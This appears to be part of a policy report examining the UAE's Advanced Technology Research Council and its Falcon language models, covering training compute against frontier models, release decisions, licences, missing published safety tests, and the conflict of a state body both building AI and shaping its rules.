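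In October 2026 TII added Falcon-Emirati, a 7-billion-parameter model for the Arabic dialect of the UAE. According to Gulf News' *New Abu Dhabi AI models speak Emirati, transcribe six languages*, TII built it on Falcon-H1 Arabic using Emirati texts, Standard Arabic writing about Emirati culture and synthetic text. It scored 84.8% on Alyah, a test of everyday Emirati speech, figures of speech, heritage and poetry. That was the highest score among the open-source models compared, but it does not show how Falcon-Emirati would compare with the best closed models.

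TII launched two other models with it, Falcon-ASR, which turns speech into text, and Falcon-OCR-Arabic, which extracts text from images and documents. Falcon-ASR has just 1.6 billion parameters, but it beat a 30-billion-parameter model on Emirati speech in TII's own internal tests. A clinic that needs to transcribe what patients say may well find a model like this more useful than a much more powerful general one.

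### How far Falcon is from the frontier

Training compute gives a rough way to test the word "frontier". For Falcon-180B the sum is

6 × (1.8 × 10¹¹ parameters) × (3.5 × 10¹² tokens) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Almazrouei and colleagues also give a compute figure of 43,500 petaFLOP-days. One petaFLOP-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the total is about 3.76 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is within one percent of the formula's result.

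The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, between five and six times as much compute as Falcon-180B. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the same year Falcon-180B came out. Though the gap is large, Falcon-180B came surprisingly close for a model built by a government institute with a new team. Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement said that Falcon-180B had used four times the compute of Meta's Llama 2, which is fair, since the formula gives about 4.5 times for Llama 2's largest version.

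For Falcon-H1-34B, the largest recent model, the sum is

6 × (3.36 × 10¹⁰ parameters) × (1.8 × 10¹³ tokens) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

TII trained its largest 2025 model with about as much compute as its largest 2023 model, using fewer parameters and more text. The leading companies were using far more compute by then. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, nearly 140 times the figure for Falcon-H1-34B.

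These numbers are approximate. OpenAI and xAI have not published the inputs for their models, and the formula leaves out later training, such as that which produced Falcon H1R. It is also slightly less accurate for Falcon-H1's mixed design than for an ordinary model. But none of these errors is likely to be close to a factor of 140.

The European Union's AI Act uses compute in a similar way. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and developers of such models must test them for serious risks and report serious incidents. Falcon-180B and Falcon-H1-34B each used a little over a third of that. If TII built the largest Arabic model from Falcon-H1-34B, it would have needed about 32 trillion more tokens to reach the threshold, and that much Arabic text probably isn't available. The European Commission can designate a model below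 the threshold as posing systemic risk, but no Falcon model in the table would trigger these duties on compute alone.

Compute is an imperfect measure of ability, but TII's own comparisons also suggest that its models trail the frontier. Even in 2023, Almazrouei and colleagues used the term "frontier models" for GPT-4 and PaLM-2, and estimated that open models were about 18 months behind closed ones in compute. The summary of *Falcon-H1* names only open-weight models as rivals. Falcon-180B was near the frontier in 2023, but the Falcon models of 2025 and 2026 are well behind it, though some are among the best for their size or language.

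### Whether TII still aims at the frontier

In 2024 Al Bannai told TIME that he was working on a larger multimodal model, one that handles several kinds of input such as text and images, to compete with models like OpenAI's GPT-4o. By then he had also begun to talk about getting better performance with less.

No later Falcon release appears to match that description. When Falcon-H1 came out the next year, Al Bannai said that AI leadership "is not about scale for the sake of scale", according to Verdict's *UAE launches Arabic language AI model* (2025). TII's *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI* described efficiency as a deliberate priority for the January 2026 models. In November, Hakim Hacid, chief researcher at TII's AI centre, told WAM (2026) that Falcon showed how to develop advanced AI without vast computing resources.

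It is less clear whether TII focused on efficient models by choice or necessity. Advanced chips come mostly from American companies, and the UAE was still negotiating for them in May 2025, when the US President said an agreement would make access possible. The Falcon-H1 report also notes that its models, particularly the small ones, were still improving when training ended, so more compute would presumably have made them better. TII may both prefer efficient models and lack enough chips to train a larger one.

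The Emirati technology group G42 has announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. One large training run there could put TII back near the frontier in compute. But the campus belongs to G42 and its American partners, and there is no public sign that the council has reserved any of it for Falcon.

TII's leaders still describe its work in frontier terms. Najwa Aaraj, its chief executive, said in Computer Weekly's *UAE’s TII challenges big tech dominance with open source Falcon AI models* that the UAE is "not just a consumer of frontier technologies" but a source of basic breakthroughs. Falcon-H1's hybrid design gives her claim some support, since it is original research on a question that many laboratories are working on, but such research is not the same as building a frontier model. On the public evidence, the council is a serious developer of open-weight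 models and a leading one in Arabic, but it was not a frontier developer in 2026.

Those overseeing Falcon are most likely to deal with fairly ordinary harms, such as the model leaking a patient's details or giving a military operator a confident wrong answer. A model of this size is unlikely to give an attacker much that better open-weight models do not already offer.

### Who decides on release

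According to TIME, the council spent millions of dollars on the 2023 models, and Al Bannai then decided to put them online for free. He reasoned that if they were as good as TII's internal tests suggested, they would make the UAE more credible in AI and attract talented people. By his own account this worked; he said "not many" people would have put the UAE on the map of AI two years earlier.

These are sensible reasons for a government research body to publish its work, and open release was valuable to outside researchers. But none of the reasons concerns safety, and the internal tests TIME described measured how good the models were. TII may also have weighed the risks, but there is no public record of who did so or whether that person could have stopped the release.

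Law No. 14 does not mention publishing research, and it does not clearly require anyone else to agree. Al Bannai could therefore probably make this irreversible decision himself, or with his board, unless the council's internal rules said otherwise.

The same official benefited from the decision, because a successful release raised the standing of the council he runs and helped him speak for the UAE's approach to AI abroad. The release also brought in partners. TIME reported that Serbia, Uzbekistan and the Brazilian state of São Paulo had signed deals with the UAE to use Falcon models. Most organisations would want someone without these interests to review the safety case first, although a person who has them can still make a careful decision.

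TII has not made public how it has decided on later releases. In May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, which should in principle have made the process more formal.

### Licences and the acceptable use policy

TII has released its models under two main kinds of licence. Falcon-7B and Falcon-40B use Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people use, change and sell the software for any purpose if they keep certain notices. Falcon-180B came with what Almazrouei and colleagues call a "responsible use license", which the Department of Government Enablement described as royalty-free and based on Apache 2.0.

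Since then, TII has used its own licence for the main releases. Malartic and colleagues describe the Falcon 2 licence as an Apache-based text with an acceptable use policy that lists prohibited uses. The Falcon H1R announcement names the "Falcon TII License". Inc. Arabia's *Abu Dhabi’s TII Launches Arabic Version of Its Falcon LLM* stated in 2025 that all Falcon models come under TII's licence. This seems too broad, because the two smallest models of 2023 are under Apache 2.0. Anyone who obtained a copy under Apache 2.0 can keep using it under that licence.

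TII usually calls all of these models "open source". Strictly, "open-weight" is more accurate for those whose licences include an acceptable use policy, because the usual definition of open source, maintained by the Open Source Initiative, does not allow limits on what people use the software for.

Acceptable use policies are common, and Meta has one for its Llama models. They give a developer a legal basis for acting against someone who uses a model for fraud, for example. TII is both a developer and part of a government. If it thinks a user has broken the policy, it can claim that the user has lost the right to use the model. A court might disagree, but a small newspaper or research group might well give up before a court ruled.

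If a newspaper used Falcon to search leaked documents about an Abu Dhabi state company and the company complained, TII, a state institute, would have to decide whether a critic of its own government had used the model acceptably. TII would be in an equally awkward position if EDGE used Falcon in a weapon system in a way that seemed to break the policy, because it would have to object to a company whose chairman runs TII's parent body. Both examples are hypothetical. EDGE may have separate terms, and there appear to be no public cases of TII withdrawing a licence.

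The policy is also hard to enforce, because TII gets no record of what people do with Falcon on their own computers. The policy probably matters most to companies and universities, which have lawyers and care about their reputations, and least to people who intend to cause harm.

The licence binds only people who use Falcon, so it does not make TII a regulator.

### What TII's papers report about safety tests

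TII's reports describe the models' performance in detail but say much less about how the models might cause harm. Almazrouei and colleagues deal mainly with pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leave "further downstream finetuning and alignment to future works". Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developers intend, for instance to refuse dangerous requests. The results chapter compares the models on language, common-sense, question-answering and programming tasks.

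This is partly justified. A base model has not yet learned to follow instructions, so testing whether it refuses harmful requests makes little sense. But TII published the weights of these base models, so anyone could train them to follow instructions without adding safeguards.

The Falcon-H1 report covers models that do follow instructions, so the same excuse does not apply. It lists 30 benchmarks for them, in these areas:

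- general knowledge and common sense
- mathematics, science and programming
- following instructions and holding a conversation
- use of several languages
- work with long documents

None of the 30 tests is dedicated to safety. The closest is TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. The smallest Falcon-H1 scored 44.1 on it, compared with 51.7 for Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3-0.6B. However, a model could avoid repeating false beliefs about history and still give instructions for writing malware.

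The benchmark results do not show how often the models refuse harmful requests, how easily users can trick them into complying, or whether they reproduce personal details from their training data. They also do not show how the models behave after someone deliberately trains the safeguards out of them, which is a particular concern for open weights. TII may have run such tests without publishing them, but unpublished tests do not help a hospital decide whether to use the model.

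How much this omission matters depends on how the model is used. Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons is less urgent for a 7-billion-parameter model than for a frontier one, and many small developers publish no safety results either. Tests for privacy and harmful advice matter more, because TII promotes Falcon for healthcare and public services. TII's *Why teaching Arabic to AI is hard* suggests using the Arabic model to summarise medical records and analyse entire legal cases.

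TII seems to rely partly on outsiders to find problems. Computer Weekly's profile of the institute presents open release as a way to get extensive community testing, followed by improvements. Outsiders have tested several Falcon models, but they can only start once the weights are public, so community testing works better as an addition to testing before release than as a replacement for it.

### Hospital and state company records as training data

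Discussing future models with TIME in 2024, Al Bannai argued that anyone can collect public data, but "the real jewel is in the private data." He said one of the UAE's advantages is its willingness to use private data, such as the records of hospitals and state-backed industries, to train proprietary models for government or business clients.

The statement was about future closed models, not the Falcon models that anyone can download. There is no public evidence that TII has since trained a model on hospital records. When a hospital runs Falcon on its own computers to summarise a patient's file, the file does not normally change the model. If TII trained a model on that file, however, parts of it could end up in the parameters, and language models sometimes repeat training text word for word.

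Medical records contain information largely missing from the web, especially in Arabic, and a model trained on them might spot illnesses earlier or save doctors much of their paperwork. Developers can reduce the risk to patients by removing names and other identifying details before training, or by asking for consent. TIME's profile does not mention which safeguards, if any, Al Bannai had in mind.

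Under this arrangement, the government would be requesting records from organisations, many of which it owns. A hospital could refuse a private company that asked for the same data, but a state hospital might find it much harder to refuse a council whose board has included the Crown Prince.

A proprietary model would also be harder to check than Falcon. An outside researcher would need permission from TII or the client to test whether it revealed personal data, and both might prefer to keep the results private.

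## The council as policy voice: who speaks for the UAE on AI

Faisal Al Bannai often speaks about how governments should handle AI, and newspapers tend to introduce him as a senior UAE official. Whether the council he runs speaks for the country on AI policy depends on what "policy" means, because the word covers at least four different jobs.

Someone who explains an AI rule at conferences may have had no part in deciding it. Suppose the UAE wanted every hospital to test a language model before using it on patient records. Someone would have to propose the rule, a body with enough authority would have to decide on it, an official would announce it, and a regulator would check hospitals and penalise those that skipped the tests.

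In the UAE several bodies share this work, at two levels of government:

| Body | Level | Proposes | Decides | States in public | Enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATRC | Emirate | Research policy | Its own research priorities and grants | Often, without a clear legal mandate | Only the terms of its own contracts |
| AIATC | Emirate | Funding and research programmes | AI policies, strategies and priorities for Abu Dhabi | Mainly through reports of its meetings | No known power over developers |
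| Executive Council | Emirate | Laws, to the ruler | General policy for Abu Dhabi | Yes | Through departments, such as health |
| Minister of State for AI and the AI and Data Authority | Federal | National AI policy, laws and strategy | Standards and guidelines | Yes, for the federal government | Compliance by federal bodies |
| Cabinet | Federal | Federal laws | National policy | Yes | Through ministries and regulators |
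| Foreign ministry | Federal | International positions | International AI policy, with the Cabinet | Yes, mainly abroad | No |

The entries are approximate, since some of these bodies are new and have published little about their powers.

### AIATC and policy in Abu Dhabi

AIATC, which the ruler created in 2024, develops and implements AI policies and strategies for the emirate, according to WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs meeting of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* (2025). By October 2026 WAM (2026) was calling it Abu Dhabi's "supreme authority" for AI projects, investments and research, responsible for "setting" policies and priorities. The new wording sounds stronger, but WAM may have changed its description without any change in the law.

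AIATC has a much better claim than ATRC to decide AI policy in Abu Dhabi. ATRC's founding law lets it propose research policy to the Executive Council, while AIATC seems able to set such policy itself.

AIATC's members are very senior. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi and, as The National noted, the UAE's National Security Adviser. Sheikh Khaled, the Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi, is vice-chairman, and Khaldoon Al Mubarak is secretary general. The eight other members who attended the October 2026 meeting included Al Bannai, Sultan Al Jaber and Peng Xiao, the long-time chief executive of G42.

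Al Bannai had also attended in June 2025. As a member he helps decide policy, which probably gives him more influence than his ATRC post alone would. But WAM's reports do not record what each member proposed or how they voted, so outsiders cannot trace an AIATC decision to him.

At their June 2025 meeting, AIATC members also received updates on the projects of ATRC, the state holding company ADQ and the telecoms group e&. In October 2026 they reviewed Abu Dhabi's progress on open AI models, which presumably include Falcon, though G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence have released open models too. Since ATRC reports on its projects to AIATC, a higher body, it would not normally be AIATC's spokesman.

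Neither of WAM's descriptions mentions a power to inspect or fine AI developers. "Implementing" a strategy for investment and research is more likely to mean allocating money, choosing partners and following up on projects.

### The federal minister, the Cabinet and the foreign ministry

AIATC's policies are for Abu Dhabi. Omar Sultan Al Olama, the federal Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, speaks most regularly for the whole country. He became the world's first AI minister in 2017. Cabral (2023), in *'Big catastrophe' looms if it takes too long to regulate AI*, called him the UAE's "most senior AI official".

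Al Olama's formal position became stronger in June 2026, when Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister, approved a new Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority and made him its chairman. The authority takes over the work of the federal AI Office, the UAE Data Office and the digital government arm of the telecoms regulator, and reports directly to the Cabinet. Its functions include proposing national policies and legislation, leading the national AI strategy, setting standards and ensuring compliance across federal entities, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*.

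The authority's mandate overlaps with ATRC's power to propose policy, but it is national and covers AI in general, while ATRC's covers research and development in Abu Dhabi. If the two disagreed about a national rule on AI in banking, for example, the authority would have the clearer right to submit its version to the Cabinet.

Who would enforce such a rule is much less clear. Mondaq's legal analysis *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority* warns against assuming that the new authority has direct powers over private companies. The UAE has no general AI law, and its charter on developing and using AI is not binding. Data protection law, cybercrime law and the rules of sector regulators, such as the central bank, still apply to AI. An expert on the region says in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why the Middle East may Have an Early-Mover Advantage in Ethical AI* that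 most of the region's guardrails are still high-level principles that nobody can enforce.

The Cabinet decides federal policy. A ministerial council chaired by Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president of the UAE, reviews policies and legislation across federal bodies. The prime minister renamed it the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development in April 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE creates Federal Authority to lead AI, data & digital government*. The new name shows that AI has become a priority, but it is not evidence that the council has new legal powers.

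The UAE's main document on AI policy abroad is its international AI policy, which the foreign ministry and the Cabinet, not ATRC, issued in 2024. If the council were the government's main voice on AI, this is probably where one would most expect to find its name.

Later international commitments also came from the state. The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026) reported that the UAE had joined the United States and eight other countries in signing the San Francisco Declaration, on protecting the technologies and infrastructure behind AI systems. A week earlier, at the Paris Peace Forum, the UAE had signed a declaration on protecting children from untested AI models. TII, by contrast, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul as a developer making promises about its own models. Its signature did not bind the UAE, and neither 2026 declaration made TII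 a representative of the state.

### What an adviser to the President can do

Al Bannai advises the President, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, on strategic research and advanced technology. Sheikh Mohamed appointed him to run ATRC in 2020.

As an adviser, Al Bannai can propose ideas directly to the UAE president, who is also ruler of Abu Dhabi, without first going through ATRC's board or the Executive Council. This may well be his most important channel of influence, but it is also the hardest to study, because there appears to be no public description of the adviser's duties and advice to a head of state normally stays private.

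He has had another federal role. His profile for the Abu Dhabi Space Debate lists him as a member of the Emirates Research and Development Council, which the government formed in September 2021 under the foreign minister to speed up research across the country. He may have left since. The seat gave him a say on research policy beyond Abu Dhabi, but the profile mentions no role in regulating AI.

His title of adviser also affects how people interpret what he says. When he calls for a new kind of safety test, an audience may reasonably wonder whether the President agrees. He could be describing government policy, proposing an idea the government has not adopted, or giving his own opinion, and he seldom says which.

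### The responsible AI round table of February 2024

Al Bannai has also spoken about AI rules as a company chairman. At the 2024 World Governments Summit in Dubai, he joined a round table on responsible AI as both secretary general of ATRC and chairman of AI71. The federal AI Office recorded the discussion in a white paper, *Towards a Future of Responsible AI*.

The paper lists 33 delegates. They included both Al Olama and the head of the telecoms regulator, officials from countries such as Egypt, Estonia and Colombia, the chief executives of Nvidia and Palantir, and senior people from Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. TII's chief executive at the time, Ray Johnson, and a G42 executive also took part. Judging by the employers listed, nobody came from an organisation that mainly tests AI models for safety.

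Two of the delegates' conclusions directly affect developers like TII. They thought laws on how people use AI were more practical than laws on what goes into a model, because developers of current language models cannot reliably trace an answer to particular training data. They also wanted to "open-source AI wherever and whenever possible", and compared open models to Linux, which had become safe and reliable without strict regulation.

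Both conclusions suited the council. A law on inputs might require TII to disclose more about Falcon's training data, while a law on use would apply mainly to the hospitals, banks and ministries that run the model. Support for open models would help TII because Falcon, its best-known product, is one.

However, the paper does not attribute views to individual delegates, so Al Bannai may not have been behind these conclusions. The World Governments Summit programme gave the delegates two and a half hours, or less than five minutes each. Meta also released open-weight models, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was there. The paper's long discussion of what language models lack, such as persistent memory and an understanding of the physical world, closely resembles arguments he makes elsewhere. There are also good independent reasons to regulate by use, since a model that is harmless for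 drafting letters can be dangerous for suggesting doses of medicine.

One participant also proposed a "digital trust" industry that would verify models and quantify their risks. Such an industry would have brought more outside scrutiny to developers, including TII.

The AI Office published the paper for information only, as a record of proceedings, and it did not create a rule. The paper is evidence that federal officials wanted Al Bannai in the discussion, and those who invited him evidently saw no problem with his holding both posts.

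### The 2025 governance summit

ATRC's most visible policy work was the Governance of Emerging Technologies Summit, which it held in Abu Dhabi on 5 and 6 May 2025 with the UAE's federal Public Prosecution as strategic partner. ATRC's *Global Leaders to Gather in Abu Dhabi for Governance of Tech Summit* (2025) promised "robust frameworks" for governing technologies such as AI and quantum computing. Al Bannai said the meeting would help create shared principles "for the benefit of all".

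The federal government supported the event. Sheikh Mansour was its patron, and the education minister, the secretary general of the Cabinet and Al Olama all gave keynote speeches, according to a press release on Zawya (2025). Al Olama said the summit "reflects our national commitment" and offered a global platform for discussing policy. Their support is some of the best evidence that ministers accept ATRC as a national policy voice, since they could have held the summit themselves.

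A summit host can choose the speakers and subjects without having authority over the policies discussed. The main policy document launched at the summit was the Public Prosecution's Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030, which Zawya presented as the prosecutors' own.

The summit's closest thing to a concrete result was a "strategic roadmap". Stephane Timpano, the chief executive of ASPIRE, presented it in the final session with Mohammed Al-Ali of TRENDS, a think tank that was the summit's knowledge partner (TRENDS Research & Advisory, 2025). It was meant to speed up global coordination, ethical innovation and institutional readiness. The full roadmap does not appear to be public, and there is no sign that a government body adopted it.

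Al Bannai himself was cautious about regulation. Cabral reported in *Governments urged to keep up with new tech* that he saw a dilemma for governments, which wanted to speed up AI experiments but also had to consider the ethics. He called overregulation "a bit challenging at the moment" because the technology changes so fast that rules that reach too far could have unintended results. He also thought it "extremely hard to put any massive brakes on" AI while countries were competing so aggressively.

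His first point is reasonable, because a detailed rule written for the chatbots of 2023 could easily miss AI agents, which can act on their own. His second is weaker as an argument about domestic policy. No single country can stop the global race, but Abu Dhabi could still refuse to use an untested model in its courts or hospitals. Al Bannai seemed to accept this, since he noted that many countries were adding checks before introducing AI services.

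The attorney general, Hamad Al Shamsi, had a slightly different emphasis, telling the summit that people should lead technology and not be led by it. The two positions are compatible, but even the host and his main partner were not presenting an agreed statement of UAE policy.

### "The UAE will not wait to be regulated"

On the morning the summit opened, The National's *Tech rules must be as ambitious as the technology itself* (2025) made the case for it in the first person: "The UAE will not wait to be regulated. We will lead by example."

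It is not clear who wrote the article, though Al Bannai is the obvious guess. Al Bannai had written for the newspaper before, about young scientists, and the article promotes the council's summit and counts Falcon and AI71 among "our" achievements. But another senior person at ATRC could have written the same sentences. The article also describes the Public Prosecution as "leading at the helm", which might mean that someone there wrote it, or might just be politeness to a partner. Without firmer evidence, there isn't enough basis to quote the line as Al Bannai's or as an official government statement.

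The word "we" is a problem whoever the author was. The article uses it for work by at least three different parts of the state:

- Abu Dhabi's government launched the AI-Native Government Strategy, which puts AI into the emirate's public services.
- The federal Cabinet is responsible for using AI to assess and draft legislation. Its secretary general described this work as a UAE Government project in WAM's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026).
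- ATRC's arms built Falcon and set up AI71.

A reader could easily conclude that one organisation does all of this, and so give ATRC some of the Cabinet's authority and the government some credit for Falcon. The intended point may have been only that these bodies are all part of one country, which is true.

The article cites Falcon as part of the example the UAE sets for others. It says that the model is open source, that the Falcon Foundation would make its development "globally inclusive", and that TII and AI71 put governance, safety and ethics first "by design". The open weights count in Falcon's favour, but they are weak evidence of good governance, since a careless developer can publish weights too.

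Better evidence would be published safety tests, a known procedure for deciding on releases, or a foundation board that includes outsiders. None of these appears to be public for Falcon. The promise to lead by example may be sincere, but Falcon does not yet give other governments much to copy.

It is also unclear what it would mean for the UAE to be "regulated". Foreign rules can affect a developer that wants to sell abroad, but no foreign regulator governs the UAE. The author probably wanted the country to write its own rules before it had to adapt to rules written elsewhere. By November 2026 it still had no general AI law, so most of that work remained.

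### The World Economic Forum centre

In January 2026, TII and the World Economic Forum announced the Abu Dhabi Centre for Frontier Technologies at the forum's meeting in Davos. The centre joined the forum's network of centres on new technology, which has members in the United States, Japan, India and elsewhere. Dubai Media Office's *Technology Innovation Institute, WEF announce 'Abu Dhabi Centre for Frontier Technologies'* describes the centre's mandate as being to lead research and "advance global policy on emerging technologies".

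The centre gives TII, a developer, an explicit role in policy for the first time. Earlier policy work came from ATRC or from Al Bannai personally. Najwa Aaraj, TII's chief executive, said the centre would combine research, "policy leadership" and international cooperation.

The centre may have only a limited effect on AI rules, however, because it focuses on quantum computing, robotics, propulsion and space systems, and includes AI only through "related" applications. Another Abu Dhabi institution, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, made a separate agreement with the forum for a Centre for Intelligent Future, which may be more relevant to language models.

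The Centre for Frontier Technologies also plans to run regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator lets a company test a product under limited, supervised conditions, sometimes with an exemption from the normal rules. The UAE already has RegLab, which can give companies temporary licences to test drones or self-driving cars. TII could design a trial, supply the robots and report the results, but only RegLab or another regulator could grant an exemption.

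Engineers who understand a technology can often help regulators write better rules, and the centre could do so by publishing the results of its trials. By late 2026, it had produced no publicly attributable rule.

### Statements in 2026

ATRC called the 2025 summit "inaugural", which suggests that it planned more, but no second edition appears to have taken place in 2026. Al Bannai made his main public statement that year at AI Everything Abu Dhabi, a trade fair and conference, where he spoke with the CNN presenter Becky Anderson on 6 October.

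He still thought that "nobody is going to slow down" in the race, Khaleej Times reported, but he went further than in 2025 on what governments should do about it. He argued that a model's builder should not be the only one to declare it safe, and he called for independent reviews, common benchmarks and safety standards that change with the technology. He said scrutiny should depend on the use, with more for an AI that makes decisions in a hospital than for one that writes emails.

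Al Bannai's proposal is a good one, and notable because he runs a developer. But he did not name a body to carry out the reviews, a date, or a penalty for developers that refused. He attended an AIATC meeting the same day. WAM's report of the meeting covers the planned data centre campus, research, talent and open models, but does not mention a system of independent testing. The members may have discussed one privately, since such reports are short. For now it is safer to call independent review Al Bannai's proposal than UAE policy.

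In the same conversation he announced a TII product, AgentGuard, which uses filters and "circuit breakers" to stop AI agents from doing things they should not. He admitted that it would not catch every failure. He also said that a country without control over a model's weights is "a hostage" to its supplier, which is an argument for building or adapting models at home, as TII does with Falcon. Both points may be right, but a listener would have struggled to separate advice to governments from promotion of the council's own work.

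He again used "we" to mean more than ATRC. In the Khaleej Times report, he said "we" were adopting the best closed models while also building open-source ones. Government bodies and companies across the UAE adopt the closed models, and TII does much of the building.

He spoke about regulation, though, as if it were someone else's job. He said the UAE's key advantage was "having a regulator that is bold enough" to understand the risks and act quickly. He did not name the regulator, and since there is no single one for AI, he may have meant the government as a whole. Anderson asked him about checks and balances when a government is investor, regulator, customer and builder at once. He acknowledged the tension but did not think it was a reason to wait for a perfect system.

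Al Olama spoke eight days later at another World Economic Forum meeting, in Dubai. In Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026), he set out a rule that none of the government's own AI agents may make a decision that could affect a person's livelihood. Officials had reviewed all government services and judged about 30% too risky to automate. The leadership wanted agents to deliver half of federal services within two years.

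He also described how the government checks compliance. WAM's *The currency of the future is trust* (2026) quoted him as saying that every deployed agent must connect to an "Agent Control Tower", with audits by both agents and humans. It is unclear how well this works, and the government does not appear to have published any audits. Still, his statement described a decision already made and a way to enforce it, at least within the federal government, whereas Al Bannai's described neither.

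The two men agree on much. Al Olama also thinks it is too late to debate slowing AI down ("that train has left the station"), and in September he complained in Khaleej Times' *Excessive focus on AI regulation can overshadow its practical benefits* (2026) that talk of regulation can distract from the benefits of AI. But he has long wanted international rules. In The National's *UAE calls for global coalition to police artificial intelligence* (2023), he said that countries could not manage the dangers alone, and in October 2026 he called for a firm deadline for global AI regulation, beginning with extreme risks such as autonomous weapons that can decide to kill. Al Bannai's views are therefore within the mainstream of the UAE government, but that is not evidence that they shaped government thinking, since Al Olama was already making similar arguments when the first Falcon model was still new.

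### How far the council speaks for the government

There is little evidence that ATRC decides or announces UAE policy on AI. The foreign ministry and the Cabinet issued the international AI policy, and Al Olama announced the red line for government agents. The state signed the declarations in San Francisco and Paris. ATRC's formal statements concern its own summit, research and models.

The weaker claim that ATRC is one of several UAE policy voices on AI, and a senior one, is much easier to defend. ATRC can organise a national debate with ministers present, and its secretary general can tell an international audience how the UAE sees AI without any obvious objection from the government. The government probably takes his views seriously, given his titles, his seat on AIATC and his access to the President. On this evidence, though, ATRC cannot commit the state to anything by speaking.

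Some official descriptions suggest a larger role for ATRC. *Advanced Technology Research Council*, a page on Abu Dhabi's small-business portal AD SME, credits it with "driving policy and regulation for agile decision-making". The page seems to date from before 2022, because it lists only TII's seven original research centres. Its description is fair for research policy, but on regulation, the founding law only allows ATRC to draft proposals about its own field and submit them to higher authorities.

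ATRC may have influenced the UAE's AI rules, but no published AI law, standard or policy in the country appears to credit its advice. Three possible examples offer little evidence of its influence. The Public Prosecution's strategy came out at ATRC's summit but belongs to the prosecutors. The round table's white paper lists Al Bannai as one of 33 delegates. The decision to create the AI and Data Authority gave more power to a federal minister, which an Abu Dhabi research body would not obviously have asked for.

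This evidence is weaker than it looks, because governments rarely publish the advice behind a decision and even successful advisers may leave no public record of their influence. It doesn't show that Al Bannai has had no effect on AI policy, but his titles alone aren't enough to credit him with a particular rule.

The council's influence on policy is most plausible in the UAE's support for open models. TII released Falcon's weights in 2023, the federal AI Office's white paper described the UAE as "advocating for open-source AI" in 2024, and by 2026 open models were among the priorities AIATC reviewed. Other people in Abu Dhabi and abroad were also arguing for open models, so this sequence doesn't prove that the council influenced the policy. But TII had given the government a successful open model to promote, which may have done more for the policy than any advice from Al Bannai.

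## Whether one body should both build AI and shape the rules for it

Developers everywhere try to influence the rules for their products, and most governments listen. ATRC has less need to lobby, because it is part of the government and its secretary general sits on AIATC, which sets AI policy in Abu Dhabi. The obvious worry is that someone will abuse this position, but the more serious argument against combining the roles does not depend on abuse.

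It has four premises:

1. An organisation that builds AI models gains when people judge those models favourably.
2. The same organisation influences the rules for AI, or the judgement of whether a model is safe.
3. Its interest in a favourable judgement biases that influence, even when its staff act in good faith.
4. No separate body corrects the bias.

The argument requires all four to be true. If they are, the rules and safety judgements will tend to be easier on the builder than they should be.

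Suppose the government considered requiring developers to publish the results of privacy tests before releasing an open-weight model. ATRC would be an obvious body to ask, since TII's engineers should know what such tests cost and how reliable they are. But TII would also have to run the tests on Falcon. If ATRC advised that the tests were not ready to be required by law, it might well be right, but nobody could tell whether it would have given the same advice about another developer's models.

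### What a public body gains from a favourable judgement

A defender of the arrangement could argue that a public body gains little from holding both roles. TII has no share price to fall when a release is late, and its government funding should give it more freedom to wait than a start-up running out of money.

This does set the council apart from private laboratories, but probably by less than it seems. The council owns AI71, which sells services built on Falcon, and it gains prestige. Al Bannai released Falcon partly to make the UAE more credible in AI, which only works if people think well of the model.

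Agencies without shareholders have pursued results before. A Cato Institute review of *Structured to Fail*, a book by the public policy scholar Christopher Carrigan, describes the US Minerals Management Service, which regulated the safety of offshore drilling, promoted energy development and collected the government's revenue from it. After the Deepwater Royalty Relief Act of 1995, the agency was expected to lease more of the seabed and bring in more money, which also helped secure its future. Revenue rose, and Congress and the industry were satisfied until the Deepwater Horizon explosion and oil spill in 2010.

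Prestige can also make an organisation more careful, because a scandal over leaked patient records would embarrass the whole country. But this mainly gives TII a reason to avoid faults that the public will hear about. An inspector who published every fault would make more of them public, so a builder that cares about its reputation can take safety seriously and still prefer not to have one.

### Advice can decide whether there are any rules

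ATRC advises but does not regulate, and the Executive Council can refuse its proposals. Ministers know that ATRC builds Falcon, so they can take its interest into account, as they would with a company.

But to do that well, they need another source of expertise to compare it with. In a government with few AI specialists, ATRC could easily be both the interested party and the main technical adviser.

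Advice can also determine whether a rule is written at all. An adviser who persuades a cabinet that a rule is premature usually leaves nothing for a journalist or a court to examine, whereas a regulator that approves a dangerous product leaves a decision with a date and a name on it.

A general view of what AI is can have the same effect. Cabral reported that Al Olama said in 2023 that it was impossible to govern AI as such, because a self-driving car needs very different rules from a language model. A government that accepts this may write rules for cars and hospitals but none for the developers of language models. The view suits TII, but Al Olama is a minister and does not build models, so the view's popularity doesn't prove that ATRC had any influence.

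*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber, 2009), an article on US agencies with conflicting goals, distinguishes two ways one agency can influence another. An agency acting as a "lobbyist" comments on the other's decisions, and its comments matter only as far as they persuade people or create political pressure. An agency acting as a "regulator" can block those decisions.

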